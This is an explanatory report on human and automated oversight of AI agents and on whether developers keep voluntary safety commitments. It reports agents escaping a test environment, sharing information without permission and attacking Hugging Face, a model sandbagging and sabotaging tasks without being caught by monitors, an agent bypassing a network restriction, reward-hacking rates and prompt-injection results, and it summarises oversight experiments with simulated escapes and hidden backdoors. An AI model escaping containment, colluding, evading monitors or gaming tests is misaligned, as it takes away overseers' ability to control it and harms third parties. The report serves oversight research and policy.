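The formula overstates the reviewer's effectiveness in some ways. Catching one harmful action is enough to raise the alarm, but when there are ten, the careful reader still misses about eight on average. If she reads the records afterwards, the money has already gone. The formula also assumes that each harmful action gives her an independent chance to notice something. If all ten are forgeries of a kind she has never seen, she may miss every one.

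Growth in volume is also easy to overlook. If the agent's work doubles to 4,000 actions a day, and the harmful ones double from five to ten, the careful reader now checks 12 percent of the actions. Her chance of catching at least one harmful action falls only from 70 to 68 percent, so her manager sees about as many days with an alarm as before. But she now misses about nine harmful actions a day, up from about four.

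### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, observed something similar at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before they are adopted. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the order.

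The total number of requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because there were more developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to read.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, people looked at more than twice as many requests as before, but the number that no person looked at grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled.

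Software quality did not visibly decline. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes did not lead to unusually many bug fixes soon afterwards. This could mean much of the old human review was unnecessary, or that the automated reviewers did it well enough. He and colleagues caution that both measures are coarse and miss security incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. A rare, serious flaw might not show up in either measure for years. The company also paid for unlimited AI tools and encouraged their use, so an ordinary firm might see a smaller rise in output and less strain on its reviewers.

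Open-source projects show a comparable pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, although one would expect non-owners' changes to be reviewed more closely.

People take longer to review code properly when AI wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. In the example above, that might raise the time per action from one minute to 67 seconds and reduce the share one person can check from 24 percent to about 21 percent.

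### When the overseer is weaker than the system

More time would not help a reviewer who can't understand what she is reading. Researchers study this problem mostly by having a weaker AI model oversee a stronger one, since they can repeat the experiment thousands of times and vary the difference in capability between the two models.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) set up four such contests between an overseeing "Guard" and a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. In the party game Mafia, the Guards are villagers who must work out which player is secretly killing them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is defending the right answer. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a harmful function in a program and the Guard inspects it. In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a company, and the Guard plays the company's monitor.

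The researchers rated the models with Elo scores, which come from chess. If the Houdini has a rating of H in a game and the Guard a rating of G, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. The researchers worked out how a model's rating in each game depends on its general ability, as measured by a public ranking of chatbots. They used this to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini were 400 points ahead in general ability.

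| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is worse than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The rates fall further as the capability gap widens. They already include the benefit of overseeing in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so if each of three stages works 80 percent of the time, all three work only 51 percent of the time.

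All the players were AI models, and the Houdinis misbehaved because the researchers told them to, so these results do not estimate how often human monitoring fails. Engels and colleagues add that many of the hidden functions would be obvious to a person, and that acting out an escape is very different from escaping.

In three of the games, improvements in general ability helped the Guard more than the Houdini, while in Backdoor Code they helped the Houdini more. Oversight may therefore keep up in many tasks if the overseer improves along with the system. Human reviewers don't become more capable with each new release, so on this evidence they would need better tools each time the system gets a better model.

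### Reasoning that is harder to read

OpenAI's automated monitors depend on a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which can reveal that an agent intends to cheat before it does. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, reports that Astra's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol". Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

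When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in a test without being detected, and it sometimes went undetected when they asked it to sabotage a task. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, which suggests the danger may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

OpenAI also found that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI sees good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer, so on its view the trade may be a good one. But METR warned after testing Sol that fewer signs of misbehaviour may only mean that a model has learned to hide it.

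Outside researchers worry more about future models. Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that can let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. None of the guidelines' scales allows for this problem. A more capable model would get a higher grade, and so more monitoring, even though the monitoring would reveal less about its reasoning.

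### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents in the tests escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had been sharing information without permission and that 700 of them joined the attack.

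People at OpenAI had several chances to notice. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What came to light | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules. | The people who led the response in July did not know how significant this was. |
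| 27 June | A security monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the agents. | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an outage. | The security team fixed the affected service, and the tests resumed. |
| 10–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face. | Nobody at OpenAI connected the agents to it at the time. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack. | OpenAI had still not made the connection. |
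| 19–20 July | Another alert led to an investigation. | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected its agents to the attack. |

The victim announced the attack three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. Staff saw signs of the agents in May and again in June, so the agents were not too clever to be noticed. The problem was that those who saw the signs did not recognise what they meant, or did not pass them on to somebody who did.

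OpenAI monitored written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its own use of coding agents, but not in these tests. The agents ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI gives its customers' systems, even though the model behind most of the attack was a very capable one that OpenAI had never released. Matching monitoring to capability would have meant watching these tests closely.

OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved those monitors using what it learned from the attack, an advantage no monitor would have had in July. Nobody outside the company has publicly checked the claim. Greenblatt notes that the agreement for the independent investigation left out how well the safeguards had worked.

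Besides pausing some of its training, OpenAI changed its monitoring rules. Its monitors must now cover all training and tests in which a model at Sol's level or above uses tools. The company is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. The test on 27 June continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. After the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

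Thirty minutes is still a long time for an agent. One that takes 2,000 actions a day around the clock would take about 42 more while staff decided what to do. OpenAI eventually aims to have software shut down severe cases by itself. This would remove the dangerous delay of waiting for people to stop the agent. People could still decide whether to restart it, since waiting at that point only loses time.

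### Fewer checks, better placed

The reviewer with 2,000 actions to check can catch many more harmful ones if she starts with the riskiest kinds. Suppose 100 of the actions are of a risky kind, such as payments to new accounts or deletions, and these include four of the day's five harmful actions. She spends three minutes on each of the 100 and uses her remaining three hours for a random sample of the rest. If she recognises 90 percent of the harmful actions she reads, she will catch 3.7 of the five on average, compared with 1.1 if she samples purely at random.

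China's framework and Singapore's guidelines for agents already recommend that a person approve risky operations beforehand, and Australia's guidance ties human review to the stakes. The random sample matters too, because it lets the company find out if it has sorted the actions badly. The guidelines leave the sample's size to the company. In Singapore's case studies, Dayos does something similar by auditing its agent's password resets every two weeks.

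Software can look at every action, but hiring enough people to do so would be too expensive. IMDA recommends automated monitoring and suggests using agents to monitor other agents, and Australia's guidance accepts automated monitoring alone for low-stakes uses. Automated checks can still miss attacks. Apollo Research, a British safety company, tested Anthropic's check with artificial attacks designed to get past it. The check missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

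Helping a person to judge is harder than replacing her on routine checks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that, in two studies, it was difficult to give useful assistance to human judges working with an AI that was usually but not always right. People come to trust a helper that is nearly always right just as they trust an agent that is nearly always right. A monitor and an agent built on similar models may also overlook the same things, so a company has some reason to buy them from different developers.

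Limits on permissions, such as the payment cap, work even when nobody is paying attention. The guidelines also cover this remedy best. China's framework includes least privilege, and IMDA advises restricting an agent's tools first. But limits are weaker against the most capable models, as the July incident showed when such models got past restrictions that OpenAI had tested. A developer of these models has to assume that some limits will fail, and needs monitors that would detect those failures.

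Someone also has to be able to act on what the monitors find. Australia's and Singapore's guidelines recommend training overseers and having a way to stop the system, while India's and Japan's call for human involvement in more general terms.

Reviewers with formal authority to override an AI system may be unable to use it in practice. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) argues that workplaces penalise people who override the system. She also mentions contractors whom OpenAI paid to grade its models' answers, and who lost their jobs after using AI to do the grading. A reviewer with a quota of 480 actions a day falls behind each time she stops to investigate one. A company that wants her to use her authority could leave investigations out of the quota.

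The guidelines take up Green's demand for evidence less than any other remedy. IMDA comes closest by asking companies to audit regularly whether their human oversight still works, but those audits happen once the agent is running. A company could do a first audit before launch. If the accounts clerk catches 18 of 20 planted invoices, her approval is a real safeguard. If she catches three, the office should set the payment cap and the agent's permissions as though nobody were approving the payments.

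## Do developers keep commitments that no law enforces?

Developers mostly keep voluntary commitments that are easy to meet or easy for outsiders to check, but they are less dependable about burdensome ones. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause their work if it became too dangerous. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some of their training later that summer, although no law required it. A company's conduct is therefore easier to predict from what it stands to lose than from its promises.

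### What a company loses by breaking its word

A company that cares only about money keeps a promise if

C < p × L

where C is the cost of keeping the promise, p is the chance that outsiders discover a breach, and L is what the company loses if they do. Customers may leave, investors may sell, staff may resign, injured people may sue, and lawmakers may respond with new rules.

Suppose a developer has promised that people will review every internal session in which an AI agent can change security settings. The reviewers cost $20 million a year. If a newspaper revealed that the reviews had stopped, the developer would lose $250 million. Customers' reactions would account for $80 million of that, investors' for $60 million, staff's for $30 million, lawsuits for $50 million and new regulation for $30 million. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the expected loss from stopping is $25 million,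 which is more than the reviewers cost, so the developer keeps reviewing.

Then the developer's main rival drops its own reviews. The developer used to release each model a month before the rival, so a two-week delay for reviews cost it no sales. Now the rival has caught up, and the delay costs the developer $30 million a year. A breach also becomes less damaging, because unhappy customers and staff have fewer places to go. The loss from customers leaving falls to $30 million, and the loss from staff leaving falls to $10 million.

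| | Rival keeps its promise | Rival breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of keeping the promise | $20 million | $50 million |
| Loss if outsiders discover a breach | $250 million | $180 million |
| Expected loss at a 10% chance of discovery | $25 million | $18 million |
| Cheaper choice | Keep it | Break it |
| Expected loss at a 50% chance of discovery | $125 million | $90 million |
| Cheaper choice | Keep it | Keep it |

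Either the lost sales or the smaller penalty alone would have been enough to change the developer's decision. But if the chance of discovery were above about 28 percent, it would keep its promise whatever the rival did.

The figure for regulation is low because the developer counts only its own share of the cost. If a new law would cost each of six developers $300 million, and the scandal makes that law ten percentage points more likely, the six together expect to lose $180 million, of which only $30 million falls on the developer that caused the scandal. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often bears the cost when self-regulation fails. Each firm is therefore tempted to leave the effort to the others.

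A rival breaking its commitment can also give a developer more reason to keep its own. A hospital that has read about the rival may pay more for a supplier that still reviews its agents. But the hospital needs to know which company still does the reviews, and it can't see either company's internal sessions.

### A promise from the chemical industry

The classic test of self-regulation without penalties comes from the American chemical industry. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of the public that viewed the industry favourably fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The researcher Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations write codes of conduct mainly in industries that people distrust. In 1989 the chemical manufacturers' association created a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

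Members accepted ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but each set its own targets for reducing pollution. They assessed their own progress every year, and their chief executives signed the results. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used emissions reports from 3,606 plants and weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. To compare plants as different as a large pesticide plant and a small paint factory, they predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below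 that prediction.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the voluntary program. King and Lenox found no evidence that joining made them improve any faster. A dirty company could use its membership to look like a clean one, since outsiders saw that both were members.

The study measured only toxic releases, but Responsible Care also covered matters such as emergency planning, where it may have done more good. The industry later tightened the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the findings by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King has since claimed some credit for the reform. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that effective programmes tend to have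 an outside threat (such as government regulation), an impartial check on compliance, and a forum where members can agree on new rules.

King and Lenox could test the industry's claims only because federal law made the plants report their emissions. AI developers publish no comparable record, such as how many risky agent sessions their staff reviewed each month. Researchers who study AI commitments mostly have to rely on what the companies choose to disclose.

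### Promises too vague to break

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed them a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. The researchers searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it met them. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on about 76 percent, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

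The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, while Apple scored lowest with 13. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74 percent, and the other companies averaged 41 percent.

A zero means that the researchers found no public proof, so a company may have done more than its score suggests. This matters most for the worst result, on the security of model weights (the files that contain a trained model), where eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores it reports.) Companies have good reason not to publish every detail of their security measures, though Wang and colleagues note that every indicator was met by at least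 one company.

A high score can be misleading too. The average for marking AI-made images and sound was 92 percent, partly because companies that make neither passed automatically. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers. To measure the effect of a promise, researchers would need to know what the company would have done without it.

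Some of the commitments were so loose that a company could hardly break them. For example, the signatories promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams and to protect children, without any standard for either. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of some child exploitation. None of the 30 indicators measured whether people watch a system while customers use it, so a company could have scored 100 percent without any such monitoring.

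### Signed but not done

A promise to publish a document is much easier to judge. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers agreed to publish safety frameworks that explain how they evaluate and manage severe risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers, seven of which made this commitment. Five of the seven had published a framework by June 2026. The other two, Z.ai in China and Mistral in France, had not.

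Anthropic and Meta say in their own reports that they have implemented most of their published frameworks, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are still implementing theirs. The Institute also found that some frameworks lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

For the Index as a whole, seven experts graded the nine developers in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the Institute averaged the grades.

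| Developer | Score on the 2023 White House commitments | Safety framework promised in Seoul | Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Published | C |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | Published | C |
| Meta | 67% | Published | D+ |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | Signed, not published | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | Did not sign | D− |
| xAI | Did not sign | Published | F |
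| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Did not sign | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Signed, not published | F |

The White House scores look much better than the experts' grades, largely because Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had done what it said, while the experts judged whether what it did was good enough. No developer got more than a D+ in existential safety, which includes companies' monitoring and control of their own models.

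The Institute's purpose is to reduce large-scale risks from technology, so it is not a neutral examiner. On two of the 37 indicators, companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The grades are best read as the judgement of seven demanding critics who give their reasons.

There is little public evidence about Chinese developers. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have published no safety framework, and the Institute says their grades largely reflect China's regulations rather than their own leadership on safety. Because the index relies on public documents, a developer that reports to a ministry and publishes nothing will score badly however careful it is, but outsiders also have no way to know whether it is careful. Z.ai did answer the survey, and its chief executive signed the statement on superintelligence,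 which none of the leaders of the American developers did. But the company had still not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, a much more modest commitment.

The Chinese companies' self-discipline pact on agents is more relevant to human monitoring, but the Index predates it. An independent check of the pact would require examining how the companies run their agents, and the pact is only weeks old.

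### Promises changed before they bind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the best-known case of a developer withdrawing its own promise. The first version, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. This self-imposed commitment was almost exactly what matching control to capability means.

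Version 3.0 removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic told Business Insider that it was responding to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. In its announcement, quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), the company argued that if one developer paused and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

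This is the right-hand column of the earlier table, and it is hard to dispute as a description of the incentives. A single company that stops may lose its customers and its influence without making anyone safer. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made its pledge. A pledge to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and if it lapses whenever rivals continue, those rivals have no reason to make or keep a pledge of their own.

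The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with honesty for openly withdrawing a commitment rather than silently breaking it later. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic had never paused under the old pledge, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have kept its word.

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also made some of the company's conduct easier to check, because it provides for published risk reports and external review of them. According to Anthropic's policy page, a revision in April gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, the power to approve the reviewers. That revision was the policy's seventh version in 31 months. Frequent revision is useful when a company is learning, but it leaves employees and customers unsure which promises will last.

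The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. All four companies once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have established a durable replacement.

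By July, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. Each would stop only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None has defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would judge, so a developer can support a pause on these terms for years without having to stop.

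Companies can also strengthen their commitments. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Months earlier, OpenAI's software had flagged her conversations with ChatGPT about gun violence. Staff reviewed them and banned her account but did not tell the police, because the company judged that the case fell below its threshold for referral. CIVICUS's *AI Governance* (2026), an interview with the researcher Caio Machado, reports that OpenAI has since revised its criteria and says it would now refer such a case.

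The monitoring in this case worked until someone had to decide what to do. A person saw the warning and acted on it, within a rule her employer had written. Machado points out that OpenAI could change the threshold again, that its pledge doesn't apply to competitors, and that no independent body can review its decisions under the pledge. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many threats the company missed or how many people it wrongly reported. The company also faces 38 lawsuits in a US federal court over the shooting, and the risk of such losses can give a company a reason to keep a voluntary promise.

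These failures need different remedies. More precise wording would help with a commitment to "empower" a team. The promise made in Seoul to publish a framework was already precise, but it lacked a consequence for ignoring it. Anthropic's pledge was fairly precise too, and Anthropic changed it openly. To make such a pledge last, a company would have to give somebody else a say in changing it, for example by requiring a regulator's consent or a year's notice.

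### Pauses that nobody had to make

The events of August and September 2026 are the best evidence that developers will sometimes hold back when no law requires it. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during misconfigured tests, and the company announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

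In September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, and that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

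Shelving a finished model is expensive, but OpenAI did it while competitors were releasing theirs. That decision is hard to reconcile with the view that a developer will always put the next release first. Anthropic's pause came six months after it gave up its promise to pause, which is equally hard to reconcile with judging companies by their pledges.

The inequality explains both decisions fairly well. The attack on Hugging Face had made the danger public, senators and regulators were asking questions, and another incident would have hurt the companies far more than the first. Both companies also had legal reasons for caution, because California's frontier law and the EU's rules for general-purpose models were enforceable by then. Their decisions in 2026 therefore don't clearly show what developers do when no law applies.

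The pauses were also short and partial, and each company decided for itself when to end its own. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. By 19 November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. The new model may well be safer than GPT-6.1 Astra, the one OpenAI shelved, but the public can't compare them because it never got to use the earlier model. No outside body had to agree that the problem was solved.

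### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

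The Accord is one page long. Each company agrees to four steps:

- It sets up internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking into other systems.
- It gives an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- It works with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls.
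- It names an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive the reports.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the signatories wrote that they would carry out the steps whether or not a law required them, and that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

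The first step is close in subject to national guidelines on human monitoring, but the Accord is less specific than most of them. It doesn't specify whether people or software should do the monitoring, or whether a more capable model needs more of it. Singapore's IMDA at least lists the actions that should wait for a person's approval.

The Accord's main advance over the 2023 commitments is the outside auditor, who could raise the chance that somebody discovers a breach. The size of that increase depends on details the signatories left open. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord provides for no common auditor or single testing method. Each company chooses its own auditor, whose report goes to its board. None of the four steps requires the company to publish even a summary of the findings, which the Illinois law will require.

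For two months the Accord had no timetable. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX in place of xAI, and set some dates. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by that second date. A federal task force that Trump announced in October should report on the risks and opportunities of AI at about the same time.

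The Accord meets King's conditions for effective self-regulation better than early Responsible Care did. It provides for an outside check and regular meetings where the companies can agree on standards. The companies also face a threat of regulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would create a federal regulator for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, the draft SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let officials require a developer to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which no American state law on frontier models does.

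That threat is still weak. The SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress loses interest, the signatories will expect to lose less by ignoring the Accord, so they will have less reason to keep it.

### What outsiders can check

How much an outsider can verify depends on where the promised conduct takes place.

| Promise | What an outsider can check without the company's help |
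|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Whether the plan exists and how it differs from the last version |
| Make a released model resist attacks | How the model behaves in tests |
| Hire an external auditor | Whether the company has named one |
| Have people review risky internal sessions | Almost nothing |
| Pause training | The announcement and the date of the next release |

Tests of released models have become more informative. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker with 17 benchmarks that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One benchmark measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8 percent of the time, two of Anthropic's models 4.1 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9 percent, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent. Models from the Chinese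 developers Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. The tracker lets outsiders check Chinese models without relying on what their developers publish.

In another test, attackers hid malicious instructions in material the model had to read. Google did best, with attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeding 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attempts, while attacks on an open model from Nvidia succeeded 94.3 percent of the time. A developer can therefore do very well on one promise and badly on another, depending on the model and the test. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests.

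Outsiders cannot tell from testing a released model whether staff watched it during training or whether anyone read the alerts. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents in an internal test, where no customer or outside tester could have seen them. To verify human monitoring, an outsider needs the logs, the staffing records and permission to ask questions.

In September Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. By November OpenAI had announced an arrangement that Zvi calls "somewhat embedded". METR's examination of Anthropic was more thorough than any published survey, even with Anthropic's redactions.

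Incident reports are another way to learn what happens inside a company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, but California's law requires it to report critical ones.

If the Accord's signatories meet their deadline, each will have hired an auditor by the end of December. Each auditor could ask for a month of logs, pick 100 sessions in which an agent could change security settings, and count how many a person had actually reviewed. The company's board would see the count, but customers and competitors would see it only if the company chose to publish it.

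## How can a non-binding guideline come to bind in practice?

A guideline without penalties can still bind a company once someone with power over the company starts to use it. A government may turn it into a compulsory standard, and prosecutors or judges may measure a company's conduct against it. Customers and insurers may write it into their contracts, and a legislature may protect companies that follow it. Usually only part of the text becomes binding, and drafters can easily leave out human monitoring because it is hard to test. Governments can also start making a guideline compulsory and then stop, as Australia did.

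| Route | Example | Who can act against a company that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A government makes it a compulsory standard | China's planned standard for agent safety | Regulators |
| Prosecutors or regulators use it as a yardstick | The US Justice Department's memo of December 2026 | Prosecutors who suspect a crime |
| Courts treat it as evidence of reasonable care | An Illinois hospital case from 1965 | The injured person |
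| Buyers and insurers require it | US defence contracts | The buyer or the insurer |
| A statute rewards those who follow it | Texas's AI law | The state's attorney general, unless the company has a defence |

### China's compulsory standard for agents

TC260's framework recommends that each AI agent have its own identity. In May 2026, China's standards authorities published GB/Z 185-2026, a series of documents on how agents connect to one another, which explains how to manage these identities. According to *Китай создал национальный стандарт для ИИ-агентов* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, a company registers the agent, issues and verifies its credentials, and can later suspend, restore or revoke them. The series is technical guidance (马, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*), so a company may ignore it.

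Phone makers now have less freedom to ignore the GB/Z series. In November, China's industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with preinstalled agents. These devices must pass tests before they can connect to the country's networks, and their agents should carry an identity code based on the series, according to 天极网's *工信部为智能体终端立规* (2026). A manufacturer that doesn't follow the series may have to explain why to the officials who decide whether its phones can go on sale.

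The notice also requires a company to file a plan with the ministry before it sends a new version of an agent to phones already in use. The plan must cover the timing, the users and data security. The company must report back afterwards, and can formally offer the service only after experts have assessed it. Australia's guidance recommends that developers tell customers about changes to a model. The Chinese procedure is much stricter, though it may not apply when a developer replaces a model on its own servers.

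The compulsory standard will take longer. On 27 June 2026, 国家标准委 (2026), China's national standards administration, ordered work on basic safety requirements for AI agents, to be completed within 18 months, by late December 2027. That is the longest period for any of the 29 compulsory standards in the order, which also covers products such as heated tobacco and electric wheelchairs. The Cyberspace Administration is in charge, and TC260 organises the work, as it did for the framework. The drafters are the telecoms operator China Mobile, a state standards institute and the national computer emergency response centre.

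Officials had reason to hurry. Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks* reports that a national database recorded 111 security flaws associated with OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, in two weeks of April.

China's planned mandatory standard for AI agents will focus on agents that companies offer to the public, according to the Chinese telecoms newspaper 人民邮电报 (*全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*, 2026). An assistant that a company runs only for its own accounts department may therefore fall outside it, even though it can empty the company's bank account. On 1 July, TC260 issued security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents (Digital Policy Alert, *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*, 2026), but these are voluntary.

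The agent policy of May 2026 instead bases binding rules on a sector's risk. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that high-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety will face compulsory standards, filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors regulate themselves. A hospital's internal agent would be in a high-risk sector but might not be a product for the public. Until the drafters publish a text, the hospital can't be sure which rules will apply.

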